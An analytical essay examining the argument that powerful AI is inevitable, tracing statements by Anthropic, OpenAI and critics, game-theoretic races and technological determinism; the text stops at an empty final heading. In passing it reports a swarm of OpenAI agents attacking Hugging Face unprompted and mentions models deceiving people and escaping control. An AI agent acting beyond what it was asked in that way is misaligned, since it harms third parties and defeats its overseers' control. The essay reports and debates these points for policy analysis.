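# The claim that AI will be built anyway, and whether it makes itself true

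## The three statements inside the claim

AI companies, and the investors and officials who support them, often defend their work by saying that someone will build very capable AI whether or not they do. Many of them also think the technology is dangerous. If the claim is true, a worried developer gains nothing by stopping, and a government that restrains its own companies lets another country take the lead. But if it is false, or true only because so many people believe it, developers and governments have more choice than they think.

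Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one of the fullest short versions of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe is too simple, with enough data and computation more or less producing powerful AI. He wrote that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company does not build it, he argued, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because nobody has a way to enforce an agreement on them.

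That passage combines three separate statements. The inevitability claim is that someone will build very capable AI, whatever any one actor decides. The replaceability claim is that if one developer abstains, another does the same work at about the same time, so abstaining changes nothing. The ceding-ground claim is that abstaining makes things worse, because hostile or less careful actors take the lead.

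Each of the three statements can be true while the others are false. Suppose someone is certain to build a technology by 2060, but the leading firm's exit would delay it by two years. The inevitability claim is then true and the replaceability claim is false. If the firms behind are just as careful, the ceding-ground claim is false too. Now suppose five equally able and equally careful firms all buy their chips from one manufacturer. If any one of them leaves, the other four will finish on the same date, so each is replaceable. But the manufacturer could stop them all by refusing to sell, so the technology is not inevitable. The ceding-ground claim can hold by itself when a technology may never work and a careful firm is two years ahead of a reckless one. The careful firm's exit delays the technology and may even mean that nobody succeeds, but it also makes it more likely that anyone who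 does succeed is reckless. If that would be bad enough, the exit does more harm than good.

The claims about replaceability and ceding ground conflict, because if abstaining changes nothing, it can't also make things worse. Amodei avoids the contradiction by saying that a single company is replaceable, but that the whole democratic world would cede ground by abstaining. Anyone who applies both claims to the same company has to mean that its replacement would be just as fast and skilled but less careful.

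Critics can also reject the inevitability claim without refuting the replaceability claim. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is. Amodei's January essay cites the same money, trillions of dollars a year, to explain why even simple restraints keep failing. These views are compatible, since a law could change the incentives and legislators may still not pass it. But Karpf also describes a handful of companies in an outright race for customers and capital, and any one company in such a race may well be replaceable.

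### Eventually and now

The inevitability claim usually comes without a date. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, and a technology that has been inevitable since then could arrive in 2027, in 2060 or a century after that. Such a forecast is almost impossible to disprove, because its defender can always say that it has not come true yet. A company deciding what to train next year needs to know whether someone else will build the technology on roughly the present schedule if the company does not. Evidence that someone will build it eventually does little to settle that.

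In his January essay, Amodei already treated the date as movable. Shortly after dismissing a substantial slowdown, he proposed holding autocracies back "for a few years" by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could then use that time to build more carefully.

By September the date had become the main point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the research that produces more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In 2026, "pacing" means slowing the growth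 of AI capabilities by agreement or law without stopping it.

Others had moved in the same direction over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement in which employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

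*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, maintained the inevitability claim, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the January essay, Amodei had argued that because nobody can stop AI, nobody can substantially slow it. By the autumn, Amodei accepted only that nobody can stop it.

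The change also makes the phrase "nearly as fast" more important than it seemed in January. If a year or two matters so much, the gap between a company's schedule and its replacement's also matters, though how much is unclear. The year or two in the September essay would come from many companies slowing down together, while one company's exit might gain a few weeks.

### Prediction, justification and excuse

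People also use the claim for different purposes, which affects how we should judge it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier (the highest level of capability anyone has reached) "than to cede that ground" to others.

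This sentence is a justification, not a prediction. It takes the prediction as a premise and draws a reason for action from it. Checking the premise against events is therefore not enough, because the conclusion must also follow, and here it follows only with the help of the ceding-ground claim. A reader could agree that powerful AI is coming regardless and still reject the bet, for instance because one more strong competitor makes everybody go faster. Amodei conceded in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argued that Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety practices outweighs that effect. That defence gives up strict replaceability, because the industry would be worse off without a company whose presence improves it.

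The claim becomes an excuse when someone with power over the outcome cites the forecast as a reason not to use that power. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes how this can happen. Industry witnesses told senators that AI was unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world in a moment. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat a pause as unfeasible, and that this belief makes a legislator's job easier.

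We can't tell from the transcripts whether Blumenthal would have pressed for a pause if one had seemed feasible. Still, his forecast is odd for a senator to make, because whether the United States pauses AI development depends partly on what senators do. He was partly predicting the behaviour of his own institution. Dally's evidence supports only the narrower claim that nobody can recall an algorithm that is already public. It doesn't follow that somebody will train the next, more capable model. That takes large numbers of chips, which Amodei proposes to keep from autocracies.

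Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's version: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the ceding-ground claim applied to countries. It depends on a prediction that one rival won't pause in the near future, not on AI being inevitable. If China would pause under some conditions, this reason for racing fails under those conditions.

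The phrase "technological imperative" has confused the debate further because it has two meanings. The popular one is that whatever people can build they will build, or must. Chandler (1995) described it in a survey of writing on technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course human choice barely alters. In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) used the phrase to mean that people who have chosen a technology must then supply everything it needs to work and rebuild its surroundings to fit. Winner's meaning therefore assumes a choice that the popular one largely denies. On his account, a power station being built to supply a data centre shows only that a society has already committed itself to AI, but someone who confuses the two meanings could take it as proof that AI was unstoppable.

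### A belief that makes itself true

People may also make the claim true by believing it. Robert K. Merton (1948) explained this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a story about a bank.

It is 1932 and the Last National Bank is financially sound. One Wednesday its president notices a crowd of factory workers at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. They have heard that the bank is insolvent. The rumour is false, but no bank keeps enough cash to pay all its depositors at once, and each worker wants to withdraw his savings before the others do. More people see the queue, take fright and join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

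A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is not true when people first hold it but becomes true because they act on it. Merton contrasted predictions about people, which can change what they do, with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In another of his examples, which is closer to AI, two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

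People who make a self-fulfilling prediction can later cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start, as the first depositor to withdraw in a bank run might. The AI race of 2026 raises the same problem, because it would look much the same whether it was unavoidable or years of predicting it had helped to start it.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) points out that telling the two apart requires a counterfactual. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to excel and therefore teaches her better, and the pupil excels. If the pupil would have done badly had the teacher expected little, the expectation produced the result. If the pupil would have excelled anyway, the teacher had only predicted the result correctly.

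By this test, the claim about AI can be self-fulfilling only if the outcome could have been different had people believed otherwise. If all the developers and governments would race whatever they believed about one another, the claim is true but not self-fulfilling. "People" here has to mean enough people to change the outcome, since one calm depositor could not have saved the bank.

The test also identifies cases where a belief accompanies behaviour without causing it. In Merton's main example, white Americans believed Black Americans to be intellectually inferior, gave them worse schools, and then cited the results as evidence. Biggs suspects the belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have produced equal schools. An AI company could be in a similar position. If it builds AI for the revenue and cites inevitability only to justify itself,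 convincing it that its rivals would hold back will not make it hold back.

Biggs adds a further condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy, that at least some of those involved must fail to see their own part in producing the result. British drivers know that they keep left because other drivers do, so driving on the left is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. A developer who says in 2026 "we would slow down if others did" already partly understands how developers keep each other racing. By Biggs's standard, the race might then be closer to a convention that everyone dislikes, though the counterfactual question applies either way.

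### Two kinds of race

How much beliefs matter depends on what the rivals want, and two cases from game theory come up most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a party that is persuaded its rival will hold back races anyway, with a better chance of winning. The parties' beliefs don't change the outcome, so the prediction of a race is true but not self-fulfilling. To avoid a race, the parties need something that changes their incentives, such as an agreement with penalties. In an assurance game, the prediction can make itself true, as the rumour about the bank did. Two sides that would both have held back race because each hears that the other is sure to.

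The Axios report of July 2026 described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, but the statements it quotes are also consistent with an assurance game. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Someone in either game could sincerely say this, because in both of them mutual restraint is better than a mutual race. The Treasury's remark about China is just as ambiguous. The difference would appear only once the rivals had actually slowed down, when a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to break its promise and one in an assurance game would keep it.

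Outside inspection is useful in both cases, though for different reasons. Amodei's September plan starts by giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In an assurance game, a credible report that the others are holding back may be enough for a developer to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sees the same report has its best chance to pull ahead, unless somebody can punish it for doing so.

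## The developers' case for building what others would build anyway

Frontier developers have defended their work with roughly the same argument since 2015. They say that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, and none of them can stop the others. They also say that the way a developer builds it affects how dangerous it is, so a careful developer at the frontier does more good than one that stays out.

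Developers have changed the rival they cite more than the argument itself. In 2015 the rival was Google. By 2017 OpenAI's founders had also begun to worry about each other, and in 2026 developers mostly cite less careful companies and authoritarian states.

### The steps of the argument

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave the usual evidence that many actors can build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They wrote that the cost of building it falls every year and that the number of actors building it is "rapidly increasing".

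Both trends can hold even if few actors can reach the frontier. A given level of capability gets cheaper, but the next level may still cost more than almost anyone can pay. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute (computing power) while our revenue is relatively small". In an account of its founding, OpenAI wrote that its nonprofit structure had to change "to attract the capital necessary for the mission". If only organisations that can raise such sums count, then "several actors" means a handful, which a government can regulate more easily than a large number.

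Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also argued that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Yet in the same post OpenAI proposed an international agency to inspect every project above a certain size, partly by tracking computing power and energy use. It also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability grows each year. An inspector who can check a yearly limit could probably check a limit of zero. A ban may still be harder to achieve, since a developer has far more to gain by cheating on a ban than on a mild limit, and more countries would refuse to sign one. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns people's willingness to accept a ban rather than inspectors' ability to monitor it.

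The developers' first reason for building AI was that they believed it would lead to a much better world. The difficulty of stopping it was only their second, so proof that somebody could stop it might not have changed their minds.

Amodei put most weight on the claim that the way developers build AI changes the risk. In November 2026 he rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He added that well-built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

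The developers are nearly fatalistic about whether people will build AI, but they think people can choose how to build it. These attitudes are consistent, since a town that can't stop a river can still build a levee. But it isn't obvious whether people can choose how fast AI develops. In January Amodei counted the speed of development among the things that nobody could change much. By September he treated it as one of the choices that determine how safe AI is.

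The conclusion doesn't follow from these claims alone. A developer could accept all of them and still do more harm than good by taking part, if it is no more careful than the rest, or if its models spur the others on and its good habits don't spread. Anthropic acknowledged in its constitution for Claude that many good and reasonable people disagree with its bet on taking part. It also conceded in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the constitution cites on ceding ground, that its whole picture of where AI was heading might be "completely wrongheaded" and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It still thought the picture plausible enough to plan for.

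Staying at the frontier also costs money, so the company has to sell its models. Anthropic calls commercial success "central to our mission", because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A developer that reasons like this has a safety argument for almost anything that raises revenue, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when safety is the real motive.

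### From Google to OpenAI's own founders

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the records of Musk's later lawsuit. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would try to recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get startup-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied that evening, "Probably worth a conversation".

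Altman combined the inevitability claim with the ceding-ground claim, though he didn't explain what was wrong with Google. He didn't make the replaceability claim, which would have undercut his proposal. If developers were interchangeable, there would have been no point in founding a new one to get ahead of Google.

Altman also considered only two possibilities, stopping AI and building it first. He didn't discuss slowing it down or having a government supervise Google's work, although he promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation". In June he was planning a public letter about regulation, which he expected more people to back once it was out, but he told Musk that he wanted to get the lab going before he released it. Musk replied, "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). The two men had settled on building AI before testing how much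 regulation could do.

In public, they gave different reasons. According to *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world* (2015), a news report from the day OpenAI launched as a nonprofit for open-source research, Altman presented its openness as a hedge against a single centralised AI. That aim could conflict with the aim of getting there before Google, because an organisation that got there first could then control AI alone.

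OpenAI's founders ran into this problem within two years. Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk in September 2017, during negotiations over a new company. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails published, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. But they said the structure under discussion gave Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

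They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Biggs points out that a belief may accompany behaviour without causing it, and money was clearly one of their motives. But their fear of a dictatorship seems to have been more than a pretext, because they eventually raised the question even though they might lose Musk's support. Musk said the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

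Musk later left OpenAI, and in 2023 he launched a competitor, xAI. Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would share human interests.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI too. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that, while at OpenAI, they had concluded that models would keep improving as developers scaled them up, with huge consequences for the economy and national security. He thought OpenAI's leaders generally agreed. The founders also concluded that a technology this important needed careful developers, because models are unpredictable and hard to control; he often says that "we grow them more than we build them."

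This explains why the founders wanted to build AI carefully, but not how one careful company makes the rest of the industry safer. Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top", which means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using competition to make rivals copy it. His definition excludes rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, an approach close to what Altman proposed in 2015.

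Much of the pressure comes from recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a practice it is known for. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Safety methods spread more directly, since any rival can use the ones Anthropic publishes. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

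Recruitment can work like this only if rivals are short of good researchers and enough of those researchers would change employers over safety. Both seem likely in AI. Outsiders must also be able to see which companies follow the practice, which is harder. A candidate can read a company's published policy but can't easily check how thoroughly the company tests a model before release.

The best evidence comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules Anthropic adopted in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. In a February 2026 review of what the policy had achieved, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its introduction, and that some companies had built similar filters to block help with biological weapons. It also reported that lawmakers in California, New York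 and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and the order of events can't show whether its rivals would have written such frameworks anyway. But the company also reported failures, which makes the review more believable. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

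The race to the top therefore seems to have spread written frameworks and filters, and to have contributed to a few laws. It has done less where restraint is hard. Anthropic introduced its existing safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, but it warned that the stronger ones in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for models "currently not possible". Slowing down may be the hardest practice of all, because a company that does so can lose the lead that gives it much of its influence.

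Amodei argues that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that its lead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Anthropic could therefore have some of this influence while speeding up the field less. Leading is justified over following close behind only if the benefit of the extra influence outweighs the harm of the extra speed. As evidence that the strategy works, Amodei points to Anthropic's record, including many occasions when it gave up revenue or a large part of its lead. Those sacrifices suggest good faith, but they don't measure how much faster the field has moved because Anthropic is in it.

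### The promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original scaling policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it when it replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

Its reason was a version of the ceding-ground claim. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer continue their safety work. Anthropic noted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare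 for, and gave up the promise based on that forecast about its rivals.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

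This argument conflicts with the race to the top, because Anthropic can't claim great success in improving its rivals and also treat all of them as reckless. The more it has succeeded in getting rivals to copy its safety practices, the less anyone loses when one of them takes the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Anthropic credits with adopting similar frameworks, were among the companies most likely to take the lead. Anthropic could answer that a written framework doesn't guarantee strong protection, or that it is more worried about other developers.

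Anthropic has kept some restraint. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers "are doing the same". A player in an assurance game behaves this way, holding back if the others do. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise while expecting never to have to keep it, and the wording lets Anthropic decide when it is confident.

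Altman wrote something similar in April 2026. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He also wrote that no AI company could ensure a good future alone. In 2015, his answer to the danger had been to build AI before Google did.

### From "untenable" to "infeasible and undesirable"

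The strongest statement of the developers' case is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which says that powerful AI might have been inevitable ever since "we first learned to control fire". Amodei thought that even a law slowing every company in the democracies would fail. He allowed only for "a slight moderation", using the lead that democracies could gain by keeping chips from autocracies. In a footnote, he said this lead would last no more than a few years, because autocracies would by then be making their own chips.

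In the same month, Anthropic explained the pace differently. It wrote in the constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It added that competition and a lack of time shaped its own work, and that it took full responsibility for its actions regardless. On this account, the pace results partly from a failure to coordinate, which people can at least try to correct. In his essay, Amodei expressed little hope of coordinating with authoritarian states.

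In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei was complaining that governments move too slowly for AI, which is less hopeless than saying they can do nothing about it.

By September Amodei was calling for the slowdown he had dismissed in January. He explained that he had seen little sense in the pauses proposed since 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, so extra time is now much more useful.

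That is a good reason to slow down in 2026 and not in 2023. It explains less well why his position has changed since January, when he objected that nobody could enforce a slowdown, however useful it might be. The dangers had become more urgent in the meantime, with AI speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, but that didn't make authoritarian states any easier to restrain.

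He proposed slowing down only as far as the lead over China allows. Developers could gain time, he wrote, "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He also wanted protection against the dangers of America's own systems, but admitted that trying to get it while staying ahead of China might be futile. In January he had treated the claim that slowing down would cede ground as a reason for hardly slowing at all. In September he still made that claim, but used it to limit how far democracies could slow down.

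In November Amodei distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it. He called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also because AI has great benefits and he believes people can build it safely. But he was convinced that developers had to slow down enough to get safely through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

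Those reasons concern whether a halt is desirable, not whether it is feasible. To show that a halt is infeasible, he would have to return to the enforcement problem he described in January, which he then thought ruled out both a halt and a substantial slowdown. If inspections and laws can hold companies to a slower pace, they also remove part of the obstacle to stopping them. The case against a halt would then rest on how much more it would require of everyone involved, and on the fact that no lead over China would outlast a long halt.

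He also made an exception, saying that if Anthropic ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This conflicts with the ceding-ground claim, since other developers would presumably carry on, but it follows from the rest of his argument. A careful developer does good only if care makes a difference, and if no amount of care can make AI safe, the company mainly speeds up AI development.

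The promise is weaker than the one Anthropic dropped in February. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause whenever adequate safeguards weren't ready in time, even if it was sure it could develop them later. Now it would stop only if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, a judgment it would make itself.

Anthropic still makes the inevitability claim, but now uses it to argue only that nobody can halt AI, not that nobody can slow it. It also still makes the ceding-ground claim about countries, but that claim has softened for companies, because a developer that slows down together with its rivals doesn't give any of them the lead. The replaceability claim has softened most, because the case Amodei made in November depends on how much one company can change the way the others build AI.

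## The case that technology follows a course no one can change

Altman and Amodei believe that nobody can stop AI but that people can choose how to build it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) argue that people have much less choice. They run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and they defend a strong form of technological determinism. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Banning some technologies and promoting others puts barriers in the stream's way, but in their view this will "only delay the inevitable". They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now.

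They first argue that each discovery depends on earlier ones. They add that inventors often make the same discovery independently at the same time, and that civilisations that never met developed similar technologies. They then argue that nobody can hold back a technology that gives its users a large and quick advantage. They conclude that someone will build AI that can do every human job, because it would give such an advantage, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

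### What has to come first

Nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric light before they could generate electricity. A "tech tree" is a chart of which inventions make which others possible. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover this tree rather than design it.

Their critics mostly accept the premise. In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply, Luke Drago agrees that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution. But such dependencies rule out only some of the orders in which technologies could be invented. Ten inventions can come in more than three million orders if none depends on another, and in only one if each needs the one before. Real technologies fall somewhere in between. Drago points out that people can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows, so defences against cyberattacks needn't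 wait for better attacks.

Having lenses doesn't guarantee that anyone will invent the telescope. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* describes a project to put every major innovation in history on a timeline and draw the connections between them, including one between revolvers and movie cameras. Because the timeline includes only what people did invent, it can show what each invention needed but not what else they could have invented.

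Barnett and colleagues also argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, citing GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as one example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But OpenAI had been trying to build very capable AI since 2015, so the short gap shows how quickly people can build something when they are already working on it and waiting for the chips.

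Drago thinks particular decisions brought AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began with donations from people who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. The estimate of decades is a guess, since nobody knows who else would have made the same decisions a little later.

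In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy concludes that people can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to turn up eventually. Inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so there are an enormous number of possible technologies, and researchers explore them haphazardly. Some technologies get an early lead by accident and keep it because they attract more money and attention. But the useful technologies may be a small part of the whole, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. Clancy therefore agrees with Barnett and colleagues that roughly the same technologies will appear, but not that they will appear in the same order or be built in the same way.

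### Inventors working at the same time

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 the US patent office recorded Alexander Graham Bell's application for the telephone as its fifth filing of the day, and Elisha Gray's notice of an almost identical design as its thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, the sociologist who described the run on the bank, as saying that independent discoveries like these are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation.

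Famous cases of multiple invention don't show how common it is. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for rival inventors. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt, including 72 in which somebody else had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries, for example, independently discovered stainless steel. Potter found no second success or near-success for the other 118 inventions, but that doesn't mean there would never have been one, since most people stop trying to invent something once they can buy it.

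Ordinary research overlaps much less. Clancy reviewed surveys and publication records in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimated that researchers independently duplicate about 2–3% of scientific papers. If a scientist drops an idea and someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10%, because important problems attract more people, and the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years would then be 12%. In one database of protein structures, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

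Very capable AI is about as popular a problem as there has ever been, so this evidence supports the replaceability claim quite well. If one developer left, others would probably reach the same capabilities, perhaps soon.

But Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray were all trying. Suppose that ten teams are working on an invention and that each has a one in ten chance of success in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within five years is 99.5%. If one team gives up, the chance is still 99.1%. If all ten give up and nobody replaces them, it is zero. All the teams together could therefore change the outcome, even though any one team's leaving would change almost nothing. Gray's telephone shows what would have happened without Bell, but not what would have happened if everyone working on telephones had agreed to stop.

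A determinist will answer that no such agreement would last, because an eleventh team could break it and take all the rewards. That may be right, but it is a claim about incentives, and simultaneous invention is not evidence for it.

The similarity between today's AI companies is also weaker evidence of a fixed course than the similarity between Hall and Héroult, because the companies share staff and ideas and may be copying one another. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, notes that the same small group of researchers keeps moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies have changed methods at about the same times. They all first trained models with ever more data and computing power, then turned to synthetic data and reasoning models, and then to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Potter tried to leave cases of copying out of his count.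 Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently started on his process for vulcanising rubber only after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

Even when many people could make an invention, the law can affect when everyone else gets it. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, an article on patent law, argues that most first inventors are bad at turning their inventions into products and delay the technology by enforcing their patents.

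### Civilisations that never met

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features the two societies still shared, including irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

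This is better evidence than the case of Bell and Gray, who worked in the same country with the same telegraph technology. But a list of similarities leaves out the differences. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

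A determinist could reply that carts may not have been worth building in those conditions, so porters and pack llamas were the efficient solution. That is plausible, but no evidence could refute a determinist who attributes every difference to local conditions, or one who says that we only have to wait, since Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago calls this unfalsifiable. He adds that the spread of a technology from one society to another doesn't show that each would have invented it.

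Determinists might also dismiss awkward cases by saying they don't come from real technological civilisations. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, objects that this is often circular. If we count a society as a civilisation only when it has roads, armies and stone monuments, every civilisation will have them by definition. Stone also survives better than other materials. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

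The same essay takes one version of the dismissal more seriously. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that an "economic force field" guides technology under capitalism, which makes its path easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. This seems to be the determinist's best answer to the missing carts. But anyone who uses it to discount premodern differences also has to give up premodern similarities as evidence, including the Aztecs.

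Modern science offers a fairer test, since political conflict has divided it twice. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed fields that Americans had barely worked on. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had failed to solve a problem for twenty years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

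So when researchers lost touch with one another, their work diverged. Clancy is cautious about this evidence, because the most important ideas may have occurred to people on both sides anyway. The evidence from the two wars is stronger against a fixed order of discovery than against the eventual arrival of a technology that everyone wants.

### Competition as the cause

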